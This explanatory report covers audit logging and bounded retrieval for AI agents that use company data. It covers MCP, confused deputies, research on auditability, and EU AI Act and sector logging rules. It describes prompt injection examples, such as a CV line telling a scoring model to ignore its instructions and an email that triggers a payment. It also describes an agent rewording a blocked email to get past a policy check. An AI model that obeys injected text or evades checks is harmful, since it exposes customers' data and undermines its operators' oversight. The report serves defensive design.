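# Logging every tool call and limiting retrieval for AI agents that work with company data

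## How AI agents use company data, and what the two controls do

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software that lets it call tools and act on the results. Companies connect agents to customer databases, document stores, mailboxes and payment systems, so one typed sentence can lead an agent to change a record or make a payment. Every request the agent makes to one of these systems is a tool call, whether it reads, writes, sends or computes something.

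Two controls help a company keep an agent's use of its data within limits that other people can check. The first is an audit record of every tool call, including the decision to allow or refuse it, which someone other than the agent's builders can examine later. The second is bounded retrieval, which restricts the data that the agent can fetch and how much of it enters the model's context, meaning all the text that the model receives at one step. Administrators kept access logs long before language models existed, and least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current task needs, is an established rule in computer security. Both controls are harder to apply to agents, partly because of how the agent loop works.

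### The loop, with an invented refund

A hypothetical firm has 40,000 customer records. A support employee asks the firm's agent to refund order 58213 because the customer reported that a kettle arrived cracked. The task needs one customer record, one order and the firm's refund policy document.

1. The employee's request reaches the software that runs the agent.
2. That software assembles the context: the firm's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new request, and a description of each available tool.
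3. The model generates text from the context. This may be a reply to the employee, or it may be a structured proposal for a tool call, such as an order lookup with the number 58213. Nothing has yet happened outside the model.
4. The software executes the call, using a key or token that it holds.
5. The result goes back into the context as more text, and the software runs the model again.

The refund takes four rounds of tool calls (order, customer, policy, payment) and then a closing reply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agents by this pattern, in which a model repeatedly calls tools on a person's behalf.

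Only the last of the four calls changes anything, but the lookups need watching too, because whatever they returned is normally still in the context when the model composes the payment call or an email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts low-risk reads as tool invocations for the purpose of authorisation, alongside payments and deletions. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, 2026) sorts access into three tiers, and the small refund uses all of them. In order of rising risk, they are searching documents, querying live systems and writing back to those systems.

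### How the tools connect

A firm can write its own connection to each system, but many developers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between an AI application and its tools. The application opens a separate client for each server, a program that provides access to a system such as the order database. Servers offer tools, documents and ready-made prompts. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, they can run on the same machine as the application or remotely. When the current version was released in July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

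In the July version of the Model Context Protocol, a tool call is a short message. The sample in the protocol's announcement contains the protocol version, the method, the name of the tool, its arguments (a search for "otters") and the name and version of the client software. The method and tool name are also in the message's header, so a gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools that checks, forwards and records each call, can act on them without parsing the rest. The sample does not identify the person the client is working for, so that information has to come from an access token or from the software around the protocol. The July version also dropped sessions, so each request is now independent of the others. This makes servers easier to run, but a firm that wants to reconstruct every step of a refund has to carry some identifier from call to call.

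An MCP connection is not evidence that anyone checks what passes through it. MCP covers the exchange of context, but the Model Context Protocol documentation leaves the management of that context to the application. Whoever builds the server or the agent is therefore responsible for limiting how many customer records a search returns. Authorisation was also optional in the November 2025 version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025).

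### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it is asking to do. For example, a valid token can show that a request comes from the refund agent without showing whether the agent may refund this order for this employee. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary access tokens carry permissions with labels such as "email.send", which specify neither the task nor the recipient. They also argue that a model's choice of tool is only a proposal, which something outside the model must authorise.

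In a conventional support application, an employee issues a refund by opening the order and clicking a button. The button runs code that a developer wrote and that does the same thing every time, and the application can check the employee's own rights before running it. With an agent, the same refund involves four parties. The employee asks for it, the model selects the tools and fills in the arguments, the surrounding software holds the credential, and the payment system carries out the call. The payment system often has no information about anyone but the credential's holder.

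An agent also has no fixed program to inspect in advance. A phone app has a stable purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. In GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions it needs change, and by then its context may contain text from strangers. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, adds that agent tasks may span several systems, run for a long time and need further privileges partway through.

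Giving every agent access to the customer database through one shared service account with full permissions is easy, but it is a bad practice because the log then records only the account's name, not who asked for a customer's data. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend that the agent act with the permissions of the person who made the request, so that the log also identifies that person. The log may also attribute a request to the wrong source if an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids this, partly because it hampers investigations.

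### Confused deputies and injected instructions

The problem of mixed authority has been known as the confused deputy problem since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing data.

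Every check had worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, but it had no way to declare which one it was using. A program like this is called a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority gets it to act for them.

Surapani and colleagues give an example of the same fault. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but the read-only restriction does not carry over. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

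The text in that email is a prompt injection, which is content that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives another example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A job candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's scoring model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. He compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever remove the risk completely. He advises assuming that an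 attacker can directly use whatever tools the model has, and deciding on that basis which tools it should have.

Surapani and colleagues accept that models trained to rank their instructions propose fewer unauthorised actions, and they treat such training as a useful first filter. But Christodorescu and colleagues observe that even if a safeguard works 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases where it fails. They also note that a simple ban on following instructions found during a task is impractical, because agents are supposed to pick up some instructions as they work. An agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and one that finds that issue 745 depends on another issue may do well to summarise both. Harmful instructions differ from these in where they come from and how far they change the task, and current agents have poor means of establishing where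 an instruction came from.

### Four ways to expose data

Company data can leak through an agent in four ways, which call for different remedies. The table applies them to the invented refund.

| Route | In the refund | Effect of bounded retrieval | Effect of a record of every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves too much | A search by surname returns 212 customer records | Prevents anything above the limit | Reveals it, if the entry includes the number returned |
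| The agent sends data to the wrong recipient | An email with the order history goes to a stranger | Limits the loss to what the agent had retrieved | Reveals it |
| The agent follows injected instructions | The customer's complaint contains a request for other people's details | Limits what the instruction can obtain | Reveals the resulting calls |
| The credential reaches further than the task | The agent's token opens all 40,000 records | Prevents excess reading, if the database enforces the limit | Reveals the reach only when the agent uses it |

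The table lists no harm that the record prevents. Surapani and colleagues note that logging after execution cannot undo an irreversible action. Sending an email to a stranger is irreversible. A gateway can refuse a call before forwarding it, but then the access rule prevents the harm and the record preserves the refusal. At most, the record can give early warning. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so a run of failed tool calls may expose them before they succeed.

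Bounded retrieval is weakest against the misdirected email. Reading an order history and sending an email are each legitimate, so a rule that checks each call separately will allow both, even though doing one after the other causes the harm. But if the agent can fetch only one customer's record, a misdirected email can contain at most that record from the database.

No sensible limit on retrieval would keep out an injection in the customer's complaint, because the refund agent has to read the complaint to do its job. As Sadalage and Chandrasekaran explain, the agent combines the three conditions that the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. They recommend narrow permissions and keeping retrieved text out of the decision to permit an action. The agent may use the complaint to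 work out what to propose, but fixed rules, which the software checks against live data, determine whether the refund goes through. The original payment must exist and not have been refunded already, and the amount must be within what the employee may authorise. They concede that injected text can still distort the proposal or mislead a person who has to approve it.

A limit inside the search tool does little if the agent's access token also works on the database directly. Limits on retrieval also don't restrict the token's power to make payments or send messages. Excess access that the agent has not yet used won't appear in a log of its tool calls, so someone has to inspect the token's permissions to find it.

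Real attacks tend to combine these routes. Christodorescu and colleagues sorted eleven attacks on agent systems by the security principles they violated. They found that the theft of data through Microsoft Copilot and a leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin each involved both excess privilege and a failure to control where private information could flow.

### The record, the transcript and the summary

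Many agent products already save the conversation, but this may not be an adequate log because it can omit the records the agent retrieved. Suppose the refund goes through correctly, but the agent looked up the customer by surname and got 212 records. The chat transcript contains the employee's request and a reply confirming the refund of order 58213. A session summary might read, "Checked customer and refund policy, issued refund." Both are accurate, but neither shows that the details of 211 other customers entered the context.

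A per-call record of the same task has four entries. The entry for the customer lookup includes the surname searched for and the number of records returned, 212, and a reviewer can find it without reading the conversation. The gateway writes these entries as the calls pass through it. A summary is usually written by the same model that did the work, so an injected instruction that changes how the model does the task can also distort the summary.

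The transcript is still useful because a list of tool calls does little to explain why the agent made them. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran imagine a bank whose agent approves a $2.4 million letter of credit in about 30 seconds. Six months later, a regulator asks why. A conventional log records which tables the agent accessed and when, so they propose also recording the result of each step and the model's reasoning for the final decision. That reasoning is worth keeping, but it is also text the model generated and does not prove what caused the decision. The surrounding text matters even more for prompt injection, since the list of calls may show an unexpected email but not the sentence in the customer's complaint that prompted it. David C suggests that firms may need to log the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. This would capture that sentence, but it would also create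 a second copy of any personal data in the context.

A gateway can only record what passes through it. If the refund agent also has a database password in its configuration and a tool that runs code, it can read all 40,000 records without adding an entry to the gateway's log.

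## Why an agent should be auditable before it is trusted

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company now needs to know what happened, whether the agent kept to policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues think the operators of most deployed agents could not answer these questions with confidence. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable.

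The claim depends on the difference between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A company can therefore have an auditable agent without ever auditing it, but an audit of an agent that isn't auditable will establish very little.

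A system can keep logs without being auditable. Developers usually write logs to help themselves fix faults, whereas *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an audit record as evidence for an auditor, regulator or incident responder, who may read it long afterwards and with only partial access to the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among its principles for agents. It makes developers responsible for building the logs and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting them.

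### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding on whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the record's protection against alteration. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, and an otherwise good record may lack any one of them.

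Suppose an agent answering a customer query tries to send an email, and a policy check blocks it. The agent then rewords the message, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the customer query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or found a way around it.

The table below takes the same email through all five parts, with gaps like those in the paper's other examples. It assumes a rule that after reading confidential records, the agent may send email outside the company only once a filter has removed personal details. In each row, only the named part has a gap.

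| Part of the verdict | The authors' name for the condition | What the record of the email lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | Action recoverability | The text of the email. The log shows that the filter ran, so the agent kept the rule, but nobody can establish what the email disclosed. |
| Context (c) | Lifecycle coverage | The earlier draft that a policy check blocked. |
| Compliance (ν) | Policy checkability | Any sign of whether the customer records were confidential, so nobody can tell whether the rule applied. |
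| Responsibility (r) | Responsibility attribution | The agent that delegated the task and the employee it was working for. The log names only the agent that sent the email. |
| Trustworthiness (σ) | Evidence integrity | Protection against editing. All the details are there, in a database table that an administrator can change without leaving a trace. |

The five parts are less separate than they look in the table. If the log had no entry for the email, nobody could check the rule either, and a record that anyone can edit weakens every other finding. Nian and colleagues acknowledge both dependencies. Their argument that all five parts are necessary also depends on how they define a verdict. Someone who only wants to know whether customer data left the company does not need the chain of responsibility. They concede that they have no formal proof that the list is complete, and they do not say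 how good each part must be before a system counts as auditable. The list still works well as a checklist for someone designing a log, because each row describes a fault that the other four would not reveal.

### A missing field can make a rule uncheckable

The compliance part includes a formal result, Proposition 1, about structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded facts, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs, and let R be the set of all fields that an auditor can recover from the log entries bearing on that rule. The auditor can decide the rule only if F ⊆ R, meaning that every needed field is recoverable. If even one is missing from all the relevant entries, the outcome is ⊥ (undecidable) instead of "comply" or "violate". The proof takes one step from the definition of "decidable", and the paper says the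 result isn't deep. In practice, it means that logging more entries cannot make up for a field that the designers left out.

Suppose the firm with the refund agent has a rule that any refund above £200 needs a supervisor's approval before payment. Its log has an entry for every payment call, with the time, the agent, the employee, the order number, the amount and the result. The agent refunds £350 on an order. To decide whether it kept the rule, an auditor needs four fields:

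- the amount
- the time of payment
- the approver
- the time of approval

The log records the amount and time of the payment. Its entries would be identical whether a supervisor approved the refund by telephone or nobody approved it, so more entries in the same format would not help an auditor tell which happened.

Read strictly, the proposition is too broad, because a missing field prevents a verdict only when compliance depends on that field. A £40 refund for the cracked kettle also lacks the rule's approval fields, but it is below the limit, so the amount alone shows that the agent complied. The missing fields do prevent a verdict on large refunds, which are the reason for having the rule.

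A field missing from the agent's log may be recorded in another system. If supervisors approve refunds in a finance system that keeps its own record, an auditor can match that record to the agent's log, provided both store the order number. An empty approval field is good evidence that nobody approved the refund if the firm can show that its system captures every approval, but the absence of an approval field is no evidence either way. Designers should therefore list the fields needed to check each rule before choosing a log format, because a field added next year will not fill in this year's entries.

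A missing entry can also contradict a claim about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, moves from single actions to claims of this kind. Its worked example is invented, and nobody has yet tested the method. In the example, a firm's policy requires an approval registered on a separate authorisation server before the agent emails an attachment outside the firm. For one email in March, the logs of the agent, the server and the mail gateway all match, so that email complied. For another, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no approval. That one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

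Supporting the claim is much harder, because the firm has to show that no email is missing from the records. If only the team that runs the agent writes the log, it can leave out an unapproved email, and the log will look the same as in a month without violations. Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that no sound method can confirm compliance from such a log alone, even if the log has valid signatures. In the example, a correctly signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway lists four. To count in an agent's favour, an audit trail therefore needs at least one record that neither the agent nor its operators write.

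### What the scan of six projects measured

Nian and colleagues argue that public agent software falls short of these conditions. They report a scan of six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) that produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner rated 269, or 44%, as critical. About 64% of all findings concerned tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it, which can let an attacker run commands or extract data.

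*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that checks Python code and configuration files for risky patterns, such as a tool that passes text from the model straight to a function that executes it. The scanner doesn't run the agents, so it had no audit records to examine. The researchers tested it on their own benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms, a precision of 87%.

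Nian and colleagues link these findings to auditability by argument rather than measurement. They reason that security is a prerequisite for auditability because a tool with unvalidated input cannot produce trustworthy records. This seems too strong. A gateway can accurately record a malicious command that an unprotected tool then runs, and that entry would be useful to an investigator. A project could also pass every security check and keep no log. Some weaknesses do affect the record, since an attacker with a leaked password might be able to alter it. But the 617 findings do not show what share of their actions the six projects record, or which rules an auditor could check from those records.

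The count also needs caution. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, a later version of the scanner raised 680 findings and classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected OpenClaw's deliberate choice to trust its extensions. The nearest comparable figure for the six projects is the 134 of 617 findings that fell in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The authors acknowledge that the scan is indirect evidence, that all their evidence comes from tools they developed, and that they examined no commercial systems. They also have not fully audited any deployed agent.

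*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a research survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives more direct support. It reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do, and found that they rarely reported protecting records against tampering. The survey selected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed others, and much of the work on runtime monitoring had not been peer reviewed. It covers research systems, which may differ from what companies run internally.

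### Objections to putting audit first

Nobody in this literature seems to argue against recording what agents do. The closest thing to a rival position is that the effort should go into prevention instead. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) treats the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as a problem of authorisation, and proposes a standard check that permits or refuses each action before it happens. This is plainly right about prevention, because a log cannot recall a sent email. Nian and colleagues reply that a refused action still needs an explanation and a permitted one still needs a trace. The same software can both check and record actions, and in their tests a tool called Aegis added a few milliseconds of delay per call. *Before the Tool Call* also criticises existing approaches for producing no verifiable audit record, so the disagreement is mostly about priority.

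An approval check can also fail without anyone noticing. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether a person's decision controlled what happened next. They replayed 100 publicly shared workflows with recognisable approval steps, all built for n8n, a tool for automating business processes, and intercepted the calls to outside services. In 59 workflows, they could compare the effects of "Approve" and "Reject" on the same action. Four of the 59 carried out the action after "Reject". One sent a customer a reply, one queued a video and one published a social media post, all without checking the decision. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote the status "Approved". The researchers chose workflows that they could interpret, so four in 59 is not a failure rate for businesses in general.

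Deng and colleagues found the fault by comparing the recorded decision with the request each workflow then made. A log that stopped at the word "Reject" would have been falsely reassuring, and recording the decision prevented none of the four actions. But a source code review that looked only for an approval step would have passed all four workflows. A log should therefore record the effect of a call as well as the permission for it.

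Another objection is that records do not explain why a model acted. TechTarget observes that a dashboard can show that an agent completed a step but cannot prove that it should have. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish what influences an action from what justifies it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a record of the sequence does not change that.

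How much this matters depends on the rule. The £350 refund broke the approval rule if no supervisor approved it, whatever the model's reasons were. But a hiring agent that recommends one candidate over another is making a judgement, and no approval field shows whether the judgement was fair. Nian and colleagues limit their result to structural rules and leave open the question of how to check rules such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer". For decisions of this kind, TechTarget suggests recording the evidence available, the agent's summary or score, and what the human reviewer saw, since a reviewer who sees only the agent's version may approve it without scrutiny. These records give an investigator more evidence, but they still don't show what the reviewer understood.

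The third objection is correct. An agent could break every rule that applies to it and still be fully auditable, as long as someone could trace each breach in a complete and protected record. Auditability alone is therefore not enough for trust. The record does let a company find breaches, correct their cause and check whether the correction worked. Whether companies use it this way is an open question. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists, as future work, field experiments on whether the availability of an audit changes behaviour.

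A firm might also be able to trust an agent for other reasons, such as a well-behaved model. Nian and colleagues reply that many failures come from changing tools, outside services and human approvals rather than from the model. They add that even a perfectly aligned model remains unauditable in a badly instrumented system, but this is true by definition and doesn't show that the system is untrustworthy. Their first point is better, because tests of a model before deployment cannot cover a tool that somebody changes afterwards. Neither point applies to an agent that is safe because it can do so little. If an agent can only search the firm's published help pages, the firm can accept the worst outcome whether or not anyone logs the searches.

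### Widening trust in stages

The argument for auditing an agent before trusting it is strongest when a company plans to expand the agent's powers based on its past conduct. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran describe four stages, applied here to the refund agent.

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do | What the company monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Recommends a refund | Review the recommendation and issue the refund themselves | Every recommendation, to measure accuracy over time |
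| Supervised | Prepares the refund and waits | Approve or deny it | Every proposal and every decision |
| Autonomous with guardrails | Issues refunds within set limits | Set the limits | Every action, with alerts for exceptions |
| Full autonomy | Issues all refunds | Make spot checks | The agent's work, continuously, with help from other agents |

Logging should be complete from the first day, even though the agent gains its powers in stages. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran point out that logging is much harder to add to a running system. Without a record of what the agent recommended in shadow mode, the company would also have no evidence for promoting it to the next stage. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran want tests before each promotion as well, because watching an agent in live use is not enough.

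A clean record is weaker evidence than it may appear. Deng and colleagues gave three models 100 cases each in which a person had refused an action, and none of the models carried out a refused action. The 95% confidence interval for each model's breach rate still extended to 3.7%. A company whose staff refuse 10,000 actions a year could not rule out about 370 breaches on that evidence alone. A clean record is also weak evidence for trusting an agent after the company replaces its model or rewrites a tool, so each log entry needs to identify the versions in use.

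Sadalage and Chandrasekaran advise basing guardrails on whether the company can undo an action, not on the sum involved. Automating a reversible $50,000 correction to an internal ledger is safer than automating an unrecoverable $200 payment to an outside account. They would require human approval for irreversible actions at every stage.

An agent that searches public help pages can be trusted without an audit trail. A company needs one once it has to show someone else that the agent followed a rule, or wants to expand the agent's powers because of how it has behaved. This requirement covers every change to a business system. It also covers reading customer records, because a lookup that exposes the details of 211 unrelated customers changes nothing in the database and may leave no other trace.

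All of these actions need more than an audit, but some need more than others. For a reversible change, such as a corrected delivery address, a good record and a person who reads it promptly may be almost enough, because that person can correct any mistake. A payment to an outside account also needs a check that can stop it, and the record can then show whether the check worked. When the agent contributes to a judgement about a person, the record can show what information the agent and the reviewer had, but someone still has to decide whether the judgement was sound.

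## What laws and standards require organisations to log

A law or contract may also require a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, to keep an audit trail. The agent's purpose determines whether the logging rules in the EU AI Act apply. The kinds of data it handles may bring it under sector rules, most of which predate AI agents and apply to any software. A contract can require the deployer to follow a standard that is otherwise voluntary.

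### Whether an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, and many company agents are not high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways a system can be high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product or a safety component of one, if the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I require an outside body to assess the product. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mentions medical devices, toys and lifts as examples.

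The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. An agent that works in one of these areas is high-risk by this route only if its provider intends it for a listed use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of uses as exhaustive. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

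The refund agent is not a safety component of anything. Its nearest area in Annex III is essential services, where the listed uses are:

- deciding who is eligible for public benefits
- assessing a person's creditworthiness
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance
- evaluating and prioritising emergency calls

Refunding a cracked kettle is none of these, so the AI Act does not require the firm to log the agent's tool calls. The 40,000 customer records do not change this, because the test depends on the agent's purpose, not on how much data it can reach. Profiling customers would not change it either, because under Article 6 profiling removes an exemption for systems already on the Annex III list but does not add systems to it.

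A modest extension of the agent's job could make it high-risk. If the firm also had it decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would fall under the creditworthiness category. If managers used it to evaluate support staff by the refunds they approved, it would probably fall under the employment category. The hiring agent that recommends one candidate over another is already high-risk because recruitment is on the list.

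The bank agent that approves a letter of credit for $2.4 million is harder to classify. It resembles a credit system, but the draft guidelines exclude systems that assess only companies. The guidelines are less clear about sole traders. They count them as natural persons, yet one example excludes a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business if the system uses only business data.

Adding a human approver does not remove an agent from the list. The European Commission also says it will assess a group of linked agents as one system if together they serve a listed purpose, so a firm cannot avoid the rules by dividing a hiring decision among several agents. Systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only removes duplicate job applications might qualify. A provider relying on this exemption must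 document its reasons and register the system.

The guidelines are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the firm expects national regulators to follow the Commission's approach. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. A company whose agent is clearly outside Annex III has no duty to document that conclusion, but a short note of the agent's intended purpose gives the company something to check proposed new tasks against.

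Other duties can still apply to an agent outside the high-risk category. If customers talked to the refund agent directly, they would have to be informed that it was an AI system, though this duty does not require a log. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date and lists an exception for internal assistants used by trained staff.

### What Articles 12 and 26 require

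According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage against a database. Such a system must record when each use started and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events matter. The article does not mention tool calls or require protection against tampering.

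A hiring agent's log would still be hard to defend if it left out tool calls. If the agent searched for a candidate's medical history, only a record of that search would reveal the risk. Article 12 has no rule requiring tool calls to be logged, so this is an inference from its purposes.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference, goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Such failures are a good reason to record what human reviewers do, but the paper's reading of the law is doubtful. Article 12 requires a record of the people who check results, but only for biometric identification, which suggests that legislators did not intend it as a general minimum.

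The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers must keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, as far as they control those logs. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Data-protection law in particular may limit how long a company can keep personal data. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial-services law must keep the logs with the documents they already keep under that law.

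Six months is a minimum, and it may be too short. If rejected candidates can bring a claim a year later, a firm that deletes its hiring agent's logs after six months won't have them for its defence. The words "under their control" matter when a supplier hosts the agent, because the supplier may hold the only detailed log. The contract should state who keeps that log and how the deployer can obtain it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

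A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is normally both provider and deployer, so Article 19, on providers' logs, is relevant as well as the two articles above. A company can also become a provider by adapting a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use such as hiring. The original supplier must then give the company documentation and technical access, unless the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July.

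### The dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the wording of Articles 12 and 26. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of Annex I. Legal 500 gave the same dates on 20 November 2026 and pointed out that they are fixed regardless of when technical standards are published, so companies should not plan on a further delay.

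If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Agents change often, so their owners may not be able to rely on this exemption for long. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the underlying model or adding a payment tool counts as a significant design change.

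For products under Annex I, the European Parliament and Council also allowed the Commission to limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission may limit the duties in Article 12 but not those in Article 26. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details, so a maker of medical devices cannot yet be sure which logging rules it will face.

### Sector rules that apply with or without an agent

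Sector rules usually depend on the type of data or business, so they apply whether a person, a conventional program or an agent opens the record. The main American ones include the HIPAA Security Rule for health data and the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 for brokers. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, binds firms through their contracts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53.

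| Rule | Who must follow it | What it covers | Minimum retention | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health insurers, most health-care providers, and contractors handling their data | Activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information | No stated period for logs; six years for documents that the rule requires | Law, in force for most since 2005 |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Specified business records, including emails about the business | Three years for emails, six for some ledgers | Law, in force; electronic storage terms revised in 2023 |
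| PCI DSS | Firms that store, process or transmit payment card data | Access to card data, among other events | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available | Contract, in force |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies; other organisations by choice or contract | Types of event that the organisation selects | A period that the organisation sets | Binding on agencies, voluntary for most companies |

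The HIPAA rule requires organisations to "record and examine" activity, so keeping a log without reviewing it is not enough. The rule does not specify which fields a log must contain. A hospital needs a record when its AI scheduling agent opens a patient's file, just as it does when a receptionist opens one. The rule does not say whether raw logs are among the documents that an organisation must keep for six years, so keeping them that long is the cautious choice. In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter version, so a hospital should check the current text before designing its log.

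Rule 17a-4 applies to records, not to the process that produced them. If a broker's agent emails a client about a trade, the firm must keep the email for three years. The rule does not clearly cover the database lookup that the agent made beforehand, so the firm could have the email but no record of why the agent sent it. Unlike Article 12, the rule sets a standard for protecting electronic records. The firm must either store them so that nobody can overwrite or erase them, or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate the original after a change.

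For the refund agent, PCI DSS may matter more than the AI Act. If the agent can see card numbers, the firm must log that access and keep the log for a year. The firm can avoid much of this work if the payment tool uses the order number and never returns card details to the agent.

The audit controls in SP 800-53 are more detailed. AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of event to log. AU-3 requires each entry to show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and the identities involved. Other controls cover reviewing the log (AU-6), protecting it from unauthorised changes (AU-9) and retaining it (AU-11). Because the organisation chooses the events, a company could follow these controls while logging only payments and no lookups of customer data. Anyone relying on a claim that a firm follows SP 800-53 should ask for its list of logged events.

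### NIST and ISO work on agents and AI logs

NIST has begun to ask how such controls should work for agents. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In the accompanying notice, NIST (2026) describes the paper as an outline for a potential project and invites comments on identifying, authorising and auditing agents.

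Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that one question in the NIST concept paper is how organisations can ensure that agents log their actions and intent in tamper-proof, verifiable ways. The project would also look at tracing an action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

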